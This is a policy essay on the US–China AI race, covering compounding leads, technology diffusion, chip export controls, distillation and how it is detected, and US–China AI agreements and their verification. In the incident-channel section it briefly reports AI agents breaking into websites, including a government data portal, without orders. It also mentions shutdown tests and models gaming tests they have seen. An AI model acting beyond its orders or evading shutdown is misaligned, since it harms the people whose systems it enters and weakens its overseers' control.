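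Theft could close the gap much faster. A thief who copies a model's weights gets the finished system, including its ability to do AI research. Open-weight releases give away the same thing legally, and distillation passes on some of a model's abilities.

In a simple model, the leader gains *a* months of progress on the follower each month through its own faster work, while the follower closes a fraction *f* of the gap each month by learning from the leader. The gap *G* then changes by *a* − *fG* each month and settles at *a*/*f*. If the leader gains one month every month and the follower closes a tenth of the gap, the gap settles at ten months. Halving *f* would double the final gap to 20 months. The gap grows without limit only if *a* keeps rising or *f* keeps falling towards zero.

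Both could happen. If AI speeds up AI research, *a* rises. If companies use their best models only internally, *f* falls, because rivals can't distil a model without access to it. METR found that Anthropic had trained three models since the summer without releasing them. But a company that keeps a model to itself gives up the revenue it could earn from customers.

A follower also needs compute to use what it learns. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices. At that rate, 100 researchers would use about $88 million worth a year, most of what Z.ai earned in 2025. A Chinese laboratory that stole an American model might be unable to run enough copies of it to match American research. This need for compute is the strongest reason to think the leader could extend its lead, but it depends on China remaining short of chips.

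### Ding's case for diffusion

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the largest gains come from general-purpose technologies, which improve work in many industries but take decades to spread. In his account, the country that spreads them best pulls ahead, whether or not it invented them first. This requires many ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to new uses, along with schools and technical standards that help them.

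Ding tests this on three industrial revolutions:

- **Britain from the late 18th century.** Historians often credit Britain's rise to its dominance of new industries such as cotton. Ding stresses the spread of machinery through many trades, which depended on a large supply of skilled mechanics.
- **The United States before the First World War.** Germany led in the new chemical industry, and European science was stronger. The United States still became the leading economy, and Ding credits machine tools and interchangeable parts, which American engineers spread from one industry to the next.
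- **Japan in the late 20th century.** Japanese companies led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected Japan to overtake them. It didn't, and Ding argues that the United States put computers to use more widely.

A few months' lead in AI could matter less than a small difference in how fast each country adopts it. Suppose a new capability reaches the United States seven months before China, but takes ten years to spread to half of American companies and nine to spread to half of Chinese ones. Half of Chinese companies would then have it five months before half of American companies did.

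Three cases can't prove a general law, and each has other explanations. Ding's theory concerns economic power over decades, so a sudden military advantage could make it irrelevant. AI may also spread faster than electricity did if it can do some of the engineering that adoption requires.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) doubt that better models will remove the delay. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. METR's doubling at Anthropic concerns tasks with checkable answers, so it may be a poor guide to how soon AI will change a hospital or an army headquarters. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume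 that it ends in superintelligence. They urge governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient, which would be useful whoever is ahead.

Comparable figures on AI adoption are scarce, and the best are about a year old. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimated that about 28 percent of working-age people in the United States and 16 percent in China used generative AI in the second half of 2025. The United States ranked 24th, far behind the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, neither of which builds the leading models. But the China Internet Network Information Center, a government body, counted 515 million users in June 2025, more than a third of China's population. Microsoft's estimates are probably less reliable for China because they are based on data from its own products.

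Neither count measures whether companies have reorganised their work around AI, which Ding considers more important than how many people have tried a chatbot. It is therefore too early to say which country is ahead in diffusion, even though China has set targets under AI Plus.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for only four years, from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. That advantage was larger and clearer than any country's lead in AI today.

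The US atomic monopoly helped end the war with Japan. It reassured Western Europe while the United States sent most of its soldiers home, and it may have deterred a Soviet attack, although historians disagree about whether Stalin planned one. But it didn't stop communists from taking power in Czechoslovakia in 1948 or in China in 1949. When Stalin blockaded West Berlin, Truman sent bombers to Britain, but an airlift kept the city supplied. The Soviet Union also rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy that would have prevented it from building its own bomb.

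One reason for these limits is that the United States had only about a dozen bombs in 1947 and about 50 in 1948, too few to be sure of defeating the Soviet Union. Another is that threatening to destroy cities was out of proportion to most disputes. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and others suggested using the monopoly to force the Soviet Union to accept international control of atomic weapons, but Truman never issued such an ultimatum.

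American intelligence also misjudged how long the lead would last. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency estimated that the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one the next month. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project, had given Moscow details of the American design. Spying saved the Soviets time, but they still had to find uranium and build reactors.

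AI differs from the bomb in ways that could make a lead either more or less valuable:

| | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on further progress | A bomb did not help design the next one | Models already help to build their successors |
| Everyday use | Too destructive for most disputes | Useful in factories, spying and hacking without open war |
| What a thief gets | A design, which still requires years of industrial work | A working system, if the thief has enough chips |
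| What a follower needs | A small arsenal that can survive an attack | Unclear, since an older model might be enough for some tasks but not others |

The first two differences support the view that an AI lead would last, while the third favours countries that are behind. If a four-year nuclear monopoly brought no lasting dominance, an AI lead of several months would have to be far more useful, or grow very quickly, to bring it.

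### What would favour each account

Compounding would look more likely if Anthropic's pace kept rising through 2027 instead of settling at about twice its old rate, and if Google and OpenAI measured something similar. AI would also have to supply more of the central ideas, which at OpenAI still come mostly from people. The most direct sign would be American models pulling further ahead of Chinese ones on private tests that include unreleased models, with the lead growing in both months and points. Outsiders may learn of such a change late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold by mid-July, and judged that the company's public report in August understated the acceleration.

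If Chinese laboratories doubled their pace about six months after American laboratories doubled theirs, with far fewer chips, that would be evidence that followers catch up. The evidence would be especially strong if American companies had kept the relevant models and methods secret in the meantime.

Ding's theory would gain support if countries that adopt AI widely grew faster than countries with better models, or if an army with older AI outperformed one with newer AI in realistic exercises because its officers knew how to use it. It would lose support if AI agents could adapt to companies and armies without much staff retraining, so that new capabilities spread in months instead of years. A seven-month lead would then matter much more.

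## Whether chip controls and curbs on copying preserve the lead

China's shortage of chips is the best reason to think the United States could extend its lead in AI. Washington tries to prolong the shortage with export controls, while American companies try to stop Chinese developers from distilling their models. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls distillation "a shortcut to more compute", because a developer that can't buy enough chips can pay to generate training data with an American model. Restricting access to either chips or American models therefore makes the other more valuable to Chinese developers.

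### How the chip controls work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rates chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022, can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. Since October 2023, exporters have generally needed a licence to send China a data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more.

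BIS reviews some licence applications case by case and applies a "presumption of denial" to others, meaning it normally refuses them. Its rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Otherwise TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, could supply China directly. BIS keeps an Entity List of companies that suppliers can't serve without a licence.

The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), writes that the controls have expanded "in fits and starts" since 2022:

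- **October 2022.** BIS restricted chips that combined fast calculation with fast links to other chips. Nvidia then sold China versions with slower links.
- **October 2023.** BIS dropped the test of link speed, so the rules now covered those versions too. BIS wanted to limit China's ability both to buy advanced chips and to make them. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay under the new limit.
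- **December 2024.** BIS tightened the rules on chipmaking equipment and added 140 names to the Entity List, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024).
- **January 2025.** The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that also covered the weights of some models. In May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule.
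- **April to July 2025.** The Trump administration restricted the H20, then told Nvidia it would allow sales again (ABC News' *Nvidia's CEO says it has US approval to sell its H20*).
- **September 2025.** BIS extended the Entity List to any company at least half owned by listed ones, in *Department of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025). It suspended this rule within weeks.
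- **January 2026.** BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips, if the buyer is in China.

The January 2026 change was a large concession, because the H200 scores the same as the H100. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT scores about 8,000 on the same measure. Under the notice in the Federal Register (2026), an exporter could ship China no more than half as many units of a chip as it had shipped to American customers, an independent American laboratory had to test the chips, and sales could not delay American orders.

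BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies that wanted the chips for data centres outside China. Those companies could still rent chips from someone else, which the earlier rules generally did not restrict.

### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close that gap. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it, although BIS normally writes its own rules. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre, anywhere in the world, will give companies based in China more than 12 million TPP of computing power. The same applies to companies from Macau and other places under a US arms embargo, and to their foreign subsidiaries.

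The threshold of 12 million equals about 760 H100 chips, each with a score of 15,800. GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*, which relays a Reuters report, rounds this to 750. An analyst at S&P Global Ratings said the threshold equals about one megawatt of power, so most data centres exceed it (Toyo Keizai's *中国依存"が裏目に出た東南アジアのAIデータセンター*).

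A cluster of that size is still useful. DeepSeek needed about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, on chips that calculate as fast as H100s, so 750 of them could do the same job in about five months. But the limit will allow fewer chips as each one gets faster. Based on figures in Tom's Hardware, Nvidia's Rubin R200 scores about 140,000, so only 86 of them would exceed the threshold.

According to National Law Review, the rule covers chips already in place if their owner starts renting them to Chinese customers. Data centres that were already doing so have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Operators must count linked data centres together, but a Chinese company might still rent just under the limit from several unconnected ones. That would work well for running finished models but poorly for training one large model. BIS also exempted computing power used only for commercial recommender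 systems, which choose the videos or products people see.

Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the US government thinks chips are especially likely to be diverted from these countries. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports.

Many Southeast Asian data centres depend on Chinese customers. The bank Natixis estimates that about 32 percent of working capacity in four Southeast Asian countries is linked to China, according to The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom*. The share would be 63 percent if every unidentified tenant were Chinese.

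### Evidence that the controls bind

Chinese developers have said for years that they need more chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen team, gave Chinese companies at most a 20 percent chance of overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years, partly because they had so little computing power to spare for research. A developer that is behind has a reason to blame its equipment, but the companies' actions support these statements. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reported that DeepSeek delayed a model that year after failing to train it on Huawei's chips.

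The new rule may already be having an effect. Moonshot rents much of its computing power abroad. Reuters' sources said the company expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses that access completely (The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). That could delay its next flagship, Kimi K4, until about mid-2027. Z.ai's GLM-5.5 is already late and could also slip into 2027. The sources were anonymous, and Moonshot's figures are a worst-case forecast.

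The effect should be smaller for China as a whole. Natixis cites an estimate that chips rented abroad provide 23 percent of China's computing power in 2026. If every Chinese laboratory lost that share, a six-month training job would take just under eight months. Moonshot expects a much longer delay because it depends on foreign chips more than most laboratories do.

Falling prices also suggest that Chinese customers are leaving. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* reports that data centres in Asia are offering spare capacity to American customers, and that the rental price of an Nvidia B300 fell 7 percent, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. But prices had started to fall before BIS released the rule.

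### Smuggling and the Megaspeed case

American prosecutors have shown that chips are being smuggled. In October 2025 a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner pleaded guilty in a scheme that the Justice Department says exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. At $30,000 each, that would be about 5,000 chips.

The allegations against Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, are far larger. The Information reported that its former chief executive, Alice Huang, had helped move about 240,000 Nvidia chips into China, according to Rest of World's *How Jensen Huang’s exit from Nvidia impacts China’s AI supply chain*. If all were H100s or H200s, the total would be more than 300 times the new threshold. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. No court has ruled on the claim, and no charges had been reported by late November.

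The Commerce Department opened an inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records, and the next month Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, according to Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. The Justice Department is running a criminal investigation. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security added Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List, citing a significant risk that they would divert chips.

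The case also led Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to resign on 12 November, after he admitted an affair with Alice Huang, to whom he is not related. US intelligence agencies believe she was a Chinese intelligence asset, according to CBS News' *Trump administration adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist after Jensen Huang scandal*. Beijing denies it, and Attorney General Todd Blanche said investigators had reached no conclusions about her (HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns Amid China Chip Scandal*). When Jensen Huang resigned, nobody had accused him or Nvidia of illegal exports, as Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026) noted. Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later, on the day of the blacklisting, after Trump personally urged it to.

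Even without the spying allegations, the case shows how slowly Washington acts. BIS listed Megaspeed 17 months after Nvidia cut it off. Bessent said other agencies had wanted the listing for months, but "Commerce has the pen."

### How companies detect and block distillation

Distillation is harder to control than chips because a developer needs only the text of a model's answers. American companies can look for suspicious customers. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) describes an early system that monitored each user's sequence of questions and flagged patterns that differed from normal use. Developers can avoid being flagged by spreading their questions over many accounts. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 700 per account, which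 a busy programmer could easily exceed. American companies therefore have to find links between accounts, such as shared payment details or similar questions.

Companies can also watermark a model's answers with a faint statistical pattern that a copy may inherit, but *DistillGuard* (2026) points out that a watermark only provides evidence after the copying has happened. To prevent copying, companies can hide the model's step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful for training, or alter the answers to make them less useful for training. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) proposes altering their style, because when a model learns to reason from another model's text, much of its improvement seems to come from imitating the style. The difficulty is making the answers less useful to copiers without making them worse for honest customers.

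If only some companies protect their models from copying, copiers may switch to other companies' models. GSMinfo reports that Moonshot turned to Google's and Meta's models when OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to distil.

### Accusations and denials

In April 2026 the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a more detailed advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. They alleged that Moonshot had distilled 18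 American models, and thought Beijing tacitly encouraged the practice but did not direct it.

China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day that the accusation had no basis in fact or law. In a statement translated in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), the ministry called distillation a neutral technique and said American developers had disclosed using it on Chinese models. Moonshot has said Kimi K3's gains came from changes to its own architecture.

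The ministry is right that distillation is common, but it didn't answer the complaint about fake accounts and disguised requests, which break the American companies' terms of use whether or not distillation is legitimate. Evidence from outside American companies and agencies also supports the claim that Chinese developers distil American models, though not every detail in the advisory. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements and concluded that Chinese developers train models on the answers of ChatGPT and other American systems, GSMinfo reported.

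### How much distillation explains

Estimates of how much distillation affects the American lead differ widely. IFP estimated that it closes about half of a 13-month lead, a figure ChinaTalk used. Bessent said in September that the Chinese "can never get ahead of us" because they distil American models, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

The newsletter Interconnects disagrees with Bessent, because a model trained on another's answers can sometimes surpass it. An earlier Claude Sonnet was for a time better than the larger Opus model from which Anthropic had probably distilled it. Interconnects considers DeepSeek's 150,000 alleged exchanges too few to matter. It estimates that Moonshot's and MiniMax's exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model noticeably, but doubts that distillation was a crucial factor.

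The best models now also depend on reinforcement learning, in which a model has to learn from its own attempts at a problem and can't use another model's answers instead. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point and that reinforcement learning produces the large gains in capability. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, wrote that Kimi K3's results "seem impossible to explain through distillation alone", according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*.

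Newer evidence suggests that Interconnects underestimated the effect of distillation. In September Anthropic reported nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges, about 12 times its February figure. One of Reuters' sources blamed better safeguards against distillation for part of GLM-5.5's delay, which, if true, means its developer was relying on distillation. Distillation probably saves Chinese developers months of work and a lot of money, but they would probably still build strong models without it.

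Blocking distillation completely may be impossible while American companies sell access to their best models. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the government's plan would frighten Chinese laboratories. The delays since then suggest that the companies' own defences have done more than the plan.

### The case against the controls

Nvidia's Jensen Huang called the controls a failure in May 2025. He said they had given Chinese chipmakers drive and government support, and that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 percent (TRT Global's *Kontrol ekspor AS atas chip AI ke China adalah 'kegagalan'*). He had an obvious interest in saying so, but Chan, who supports controls, has made a similar point about the long run.

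Recent sales support part of the argument. The research firm IDC counted these shipments of AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, as Rest of World reports:

| Supplier | Chips shipped | Share of market | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 678,000 | 34% | Down 44% |
| Huawei | 572,000 | 28% | Up from more than 300,000 |
| Alibaba's T-Head | Not given | 7% | Not given |
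| Cambricon | Not given | 5% | Not given |

Huawei's shipments nearly doubled, but the increase replaced only about half of the chips Nvidia no longer sold. Even if all 572,000 Huawei chips could do low-precision calculations as fast as the Ascend 950DT, they would match only about 33,000 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, and Nvidia sells millions of chips a year.

Shipments are also a poor measure of what China can produce. Huawei built some earlier AI chips around parts that TSMC had made for another customer, and it may still be using up its stock of them. The November rule makes it harder for Chinese designers to use foreign factories this way. In September 2025 Chinese chipmakers hoped to triple their total output of AI chips in 2026, according to Diena.lt's *Kinija imasi veiksmų prieš JAV technologijų gigantę*. If Huawei tripled its shipments from their early 2026 level, they would match about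 100,000 Rubins every six months. China would still be far behind in total computing power, but that might be enough to train a few frontier models.

Selling China more American chips might not have kept it dependent on them. Beijing warned Chinese companies against Nvidia's H20 in August 2025, soon after Washington agreed to allow its sale. In September a regulator told ByteDance and Alibaba to cancel orders for another Nvidia chip designed for China. China's leaders wanted a domestic chip programme regardless of the controls, though the controls probably sped it up.

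The controls also cost American companies money. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion of H20 inventory in 2025, according to Observer's *Nvidia Posts Record Revenue But Faces $4.5B Hit from China Chip Ban* (2025). Customers based in China still brought in $7.9 billion, or about 8 percent of its revenue, in the three months to July 2026. Losing all of that revenue would hurt shareholders but leave Nvidia with plenty of money for research. Data-centre owners in Southeast Asia may suffer more, because many borrowed to build. Natixis cites a calculation that a cluster funded mostly by debt must be rented out about 80 percent of the time to cover its monthly costs.

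Retaliation is the more serious drawback. China refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers use in magnets for motors and missiles. The day after the December 2024 chip rules, Beijing banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which the electronics and defence industries need. In October 2025, ten days after BIS extended the Entity List to subsidiaries, Beijing announced broad controls on rare earths. The two governments then suspended the subsidiary rule and the rare earth controls. The American suspension now lasts until 10 January 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *U.S. Blacklists 32 Firms from China, India Over Security Fears*.

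China had therefore forced Washington to give up a control, at least temporarily. Beijing had also restricted rare earth exports in April 2025 in response to tariffs, so ending the chip controls would not remove the danger of further restrictions. To reduce that danger, the United States and its allies would need their own mines and refineries, which take years to build.

### What would settle the dispute

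Nobody can observe what Chinese laboratories would have built with unlimited American chips. Kimi K3's success might mean that the controls failed, or that Moonshot would have taken first place without them. Estimates of the controls' effect, such as IFP's, depend on assumptions about how much extra computing power improves a model. The autumn of 2026 is especially hard to interpret because American companies strengthened their defences against distillation shortly before Washington restricted rented chips.

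Comparing Chinese companies could help separate the effect of the chip rule from that of the defences against distillation. Moonshot prefers to rent chips abroad, while DeepSeek is adapting its software to Huawei's. Both face the same defences against distillation. If Moonshot falls behind schedule in 2027 and DeepSeek doesn't, the chip rule is the more likely cause. If both slip by similar amounts, those defences or some other shared problem would be a better explanation. Two companies are a small sample, and DeepSeek's results will also depend on how well Huawei's chips work.

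BIS could provide better evidence by publishing how many licences it grants after the February deadline and how much computing power they cover. Generous licensing would mean the rule had changed little. Court records from the Megaspeed investigation might show how many chips reached China, and so how far off earlier estimates of Chinese computing power were.

By the end of 2028, the most useful evidence will be how many advanced chips Chinese factories make without foreign parts, and whether a Chinese laboratory has trained a frontier model entirely on them. If one has, and others can do the same at a reasonable cost, American controls will have lost most of their power to hold China back. The controls will still matter if Chinese developers are still stockpiling Nvidia chips.

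## What Washington and Beijing can agree on

If Chinese factories learn to make enough good AI chips, Washington will need Beijing's consent to limit what Chinese laboratories build. Many supporters of US dominance doubt that any agreement with the Party would hold. If they are right, the United States has few alternatives to staying ahead, but dominance is less necessary if Beijing would keep even some agreements. So far the two governments have agreed on very little, and almost none of it requires either side to give anything up.

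### From Lima to Shenzhen

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, but China had not. The promise required little of either country, since neither was known to be planning to let a machine launch its missiles. It also doesn't cover AI that advises leaders, so a faulty system could still warn a president of an attack that wasn't happening.

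American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but no regular dialogue followed. Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reported that the first session took place in September as part of the two countries' regular trade consultations. Later that month, the two presidents formally established the dialogue and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.

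Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

### How the American and Chinese accounts differ

Both governments published lists of what they had agreed in September. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American wording, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese wording. ABC Color's *China y EEUU alcanzan acuerdo sobre carbón y establecen canal de diálogo* (2026) covers the American position on arms control. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) gives the Chinese account of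 Shenzhen, and Bessent's interview gives the American one.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (September) | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, meeting next by November | "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, meeting next in November |
| Incident channel (September) | Agreed, without a definition of an incident | The same |
| Name of the technology (September) | Both leaders will call it "super intelligence" | Not on the list, which uses "AI" |
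| Nuclear arms control (September) | Trump called for talks between the United States, Russia and China | Not on the list |
| Military AI (November) | Humans should always be involved in military decisions | AI should always remain under human control, with nothing about military decisions |

The September texts on the dialogue and the channel match almost word for word, so negotiators probably settled the wording together. The Shenzhen understanding is much less secure because, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported, no written statement released after the talks included it. The narrower 2024 promise on nuclear weapons therefore has a firmer basis than the broader one on military AI.

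Bessent also described the understanding in three ways. He said humans should be involved in "any military decisions", then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions", and later that no major operation should start without a person. The US Navy has long had guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically. The first version would forbid them from firing that way, but the other two probably wouldn't.

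Neither government has explained which actions are "major" or how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is expanding its use of autonomous weapons. Frudd (2026) notes in *Bessent* that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. A person would still be involved, but only to approve the machine's choice.

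### What counts as an incident, and who answers

Before the September summit, the United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). But Berkowitz found it unclear what would trigger an alert or what each side would have to tell the other (2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, a break-in using AI or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

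The researcher Christopher LaRoche describes a case where the channel could help. OpenAI's agents have already broken into websites without orders, including an Australian government data portal. If American AI agents did the same to a Chinese power company, Beijing might think it was under attack. For a warning to help, the American lab would have to notice what its agents were doing and tell Washington quickly. Washington would then have to reach a Chinese official with the authority to hold back a response, and that official would have to believe the message.

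The hardest part may be convincing the other government that the agents escaped, because a government could make the same claim to excuse a deliberate attack. The United States could support its claim with the agents' activity logs, but sharing them might show China what the best American models can do.

Nobody has said publicly who would answer a call on the channel. Bessent negotiated it and the AI talks began within the trade consultations, but a finance ministry is poorly suited to handling an urgent overnight report of a cyberattack. A call on a military line might go unanswered, as in February 2023, when China's defence minister declined one from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The two armed forces have now agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication, according to Xinhua's September list.

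The two presidents' next chance to settle these details is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. As of 5 December, neither government had announced an AI agreement for them to sign there. In July, sources described the summit as a backdrop for a Trump-Xi meeting (Patrick, 2026, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*). A wider G20 agreement on AI looks unlikely because the United States has asked the group not to govern the technology, according to Stan.

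### How much trust each kind of agreement needs

A hotline requires the least trust because each side can check what it hears against its own intelligence, and neither has to give up any capability. If the other side lies or doesn't answer, a country is little worse off than it would be without the line, unless it delayed its defences while waiting for a reply.

Sharing testing methods requires more cooperation. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Chinese account of the meeting lists no such exchange.

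Some of these methods would be much safer to share than others. A test of whether a model shuts down when told to gives a rival little military help, but a detailed test of whether a model can help make a pathogen might reveal how to make one. Developers could also train their models to pass a test they had seen, so the two governments might share general methods but keep the exact questions secret.

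A binding limit on training needs the most trust, because a country that complied could fall behind one that cheated. With good verification, each government would have to rely less on the other's word.

### How to verify a limit on frontier training

Suppose both countries agreed that nobody would use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, the level at which Biden's 2023 order required companies to report to the government. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second during training, so a run of that size would take about 2.9 million chip-days.

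| H100 chips | Time to reach the limit | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 years | 1.3 megawatts |
| 10,000 | 9.5 months | 13 megawatts |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 130 megawatts |

Inspectors could ignore a university with a few hundred chips and concentrate on large clusters. They would need several inspection methods, because a cheater could evade any single one.

**Counting chips** would show whether each country had declared all its large clusters. Few factories make the best chips, so new chips would be fairly easy to record. Existing chips would be harder to find. The Information reported that Megaspeed had moved 240,000 chips into China. If it did, and the chips were in one hidden cluster, they could finish the forbidden run in 12 days. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional software that shows which country its chips are in. China would have to adopt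 something similar for Huawei's chips.

**Monitoring data centres** from outside already works for the largest sites. Satellites can detect construction and cooling equipment, and a site drawing 130 megawatts needs a substantial power connection. But a 13-megawatt site looks much like any other data centre, and several such sites could work on one model together.

Inspectors could confirm that the chips in a building match those declared, and they could start soon if both governments let them in. Finding out what the chips are doing is much harder, because the same cluster can train a new model or answer customers' questions. Training and answering questions also look increasingly alike, because reinforcement learning, a training method, requires a model to generate many answers.

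One proposed solution is for developers to save regular snapshots of each training run. Inspectors would repeat a few randomly chosen stretches of the run on a computer both sides trust and check that the results match the snapshots. But neither side has a computer that the other would trust with its most valuable model.

**Whistleblowers** could reveal projects that other methods miss. California passed a law in 2025 that protects employees who report serious dangers at frontier AI companies. A Chinese engineer who told foreigners about a secret project could go to prison, so verification in China could not depend on people coming forward.

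In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues found that governments could eventually verify agreements through six largely independent approaches, which rely on security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to chips, and people. But they warned that engineers had yet to build or thoroughly test some of the technology. Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute were more optimistic in a 2025 draft treaty to prevent superintelligence. They thought their plan would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it at once, but acknowledged that better algorithms could undermine it.

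Better algorithms are a serious problem for any fixed limit on computing power. If developers needed a third as much each year for the same result, after two years 10²⁶ calculations would achieve what takes nine times as many today. The limit would have to keep falling, and inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller clusters.

### A treaty that worked and a treaty that Moscow broke

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them. Inspectors watched the destruction, and each country stationed a team outside one of the other's missile factories for 13 years. The complete ban also made checking easier, because even one missile would be proof of cheating.

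Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 Washington accused Russia of testing a forbidden missile, and the United States withdrew in 2019. The treaty still removed a whole class of missiles from Europe for many years, although Washington and Moscow did not trust each other when they signed it.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed the deaths on bad meat. The West learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

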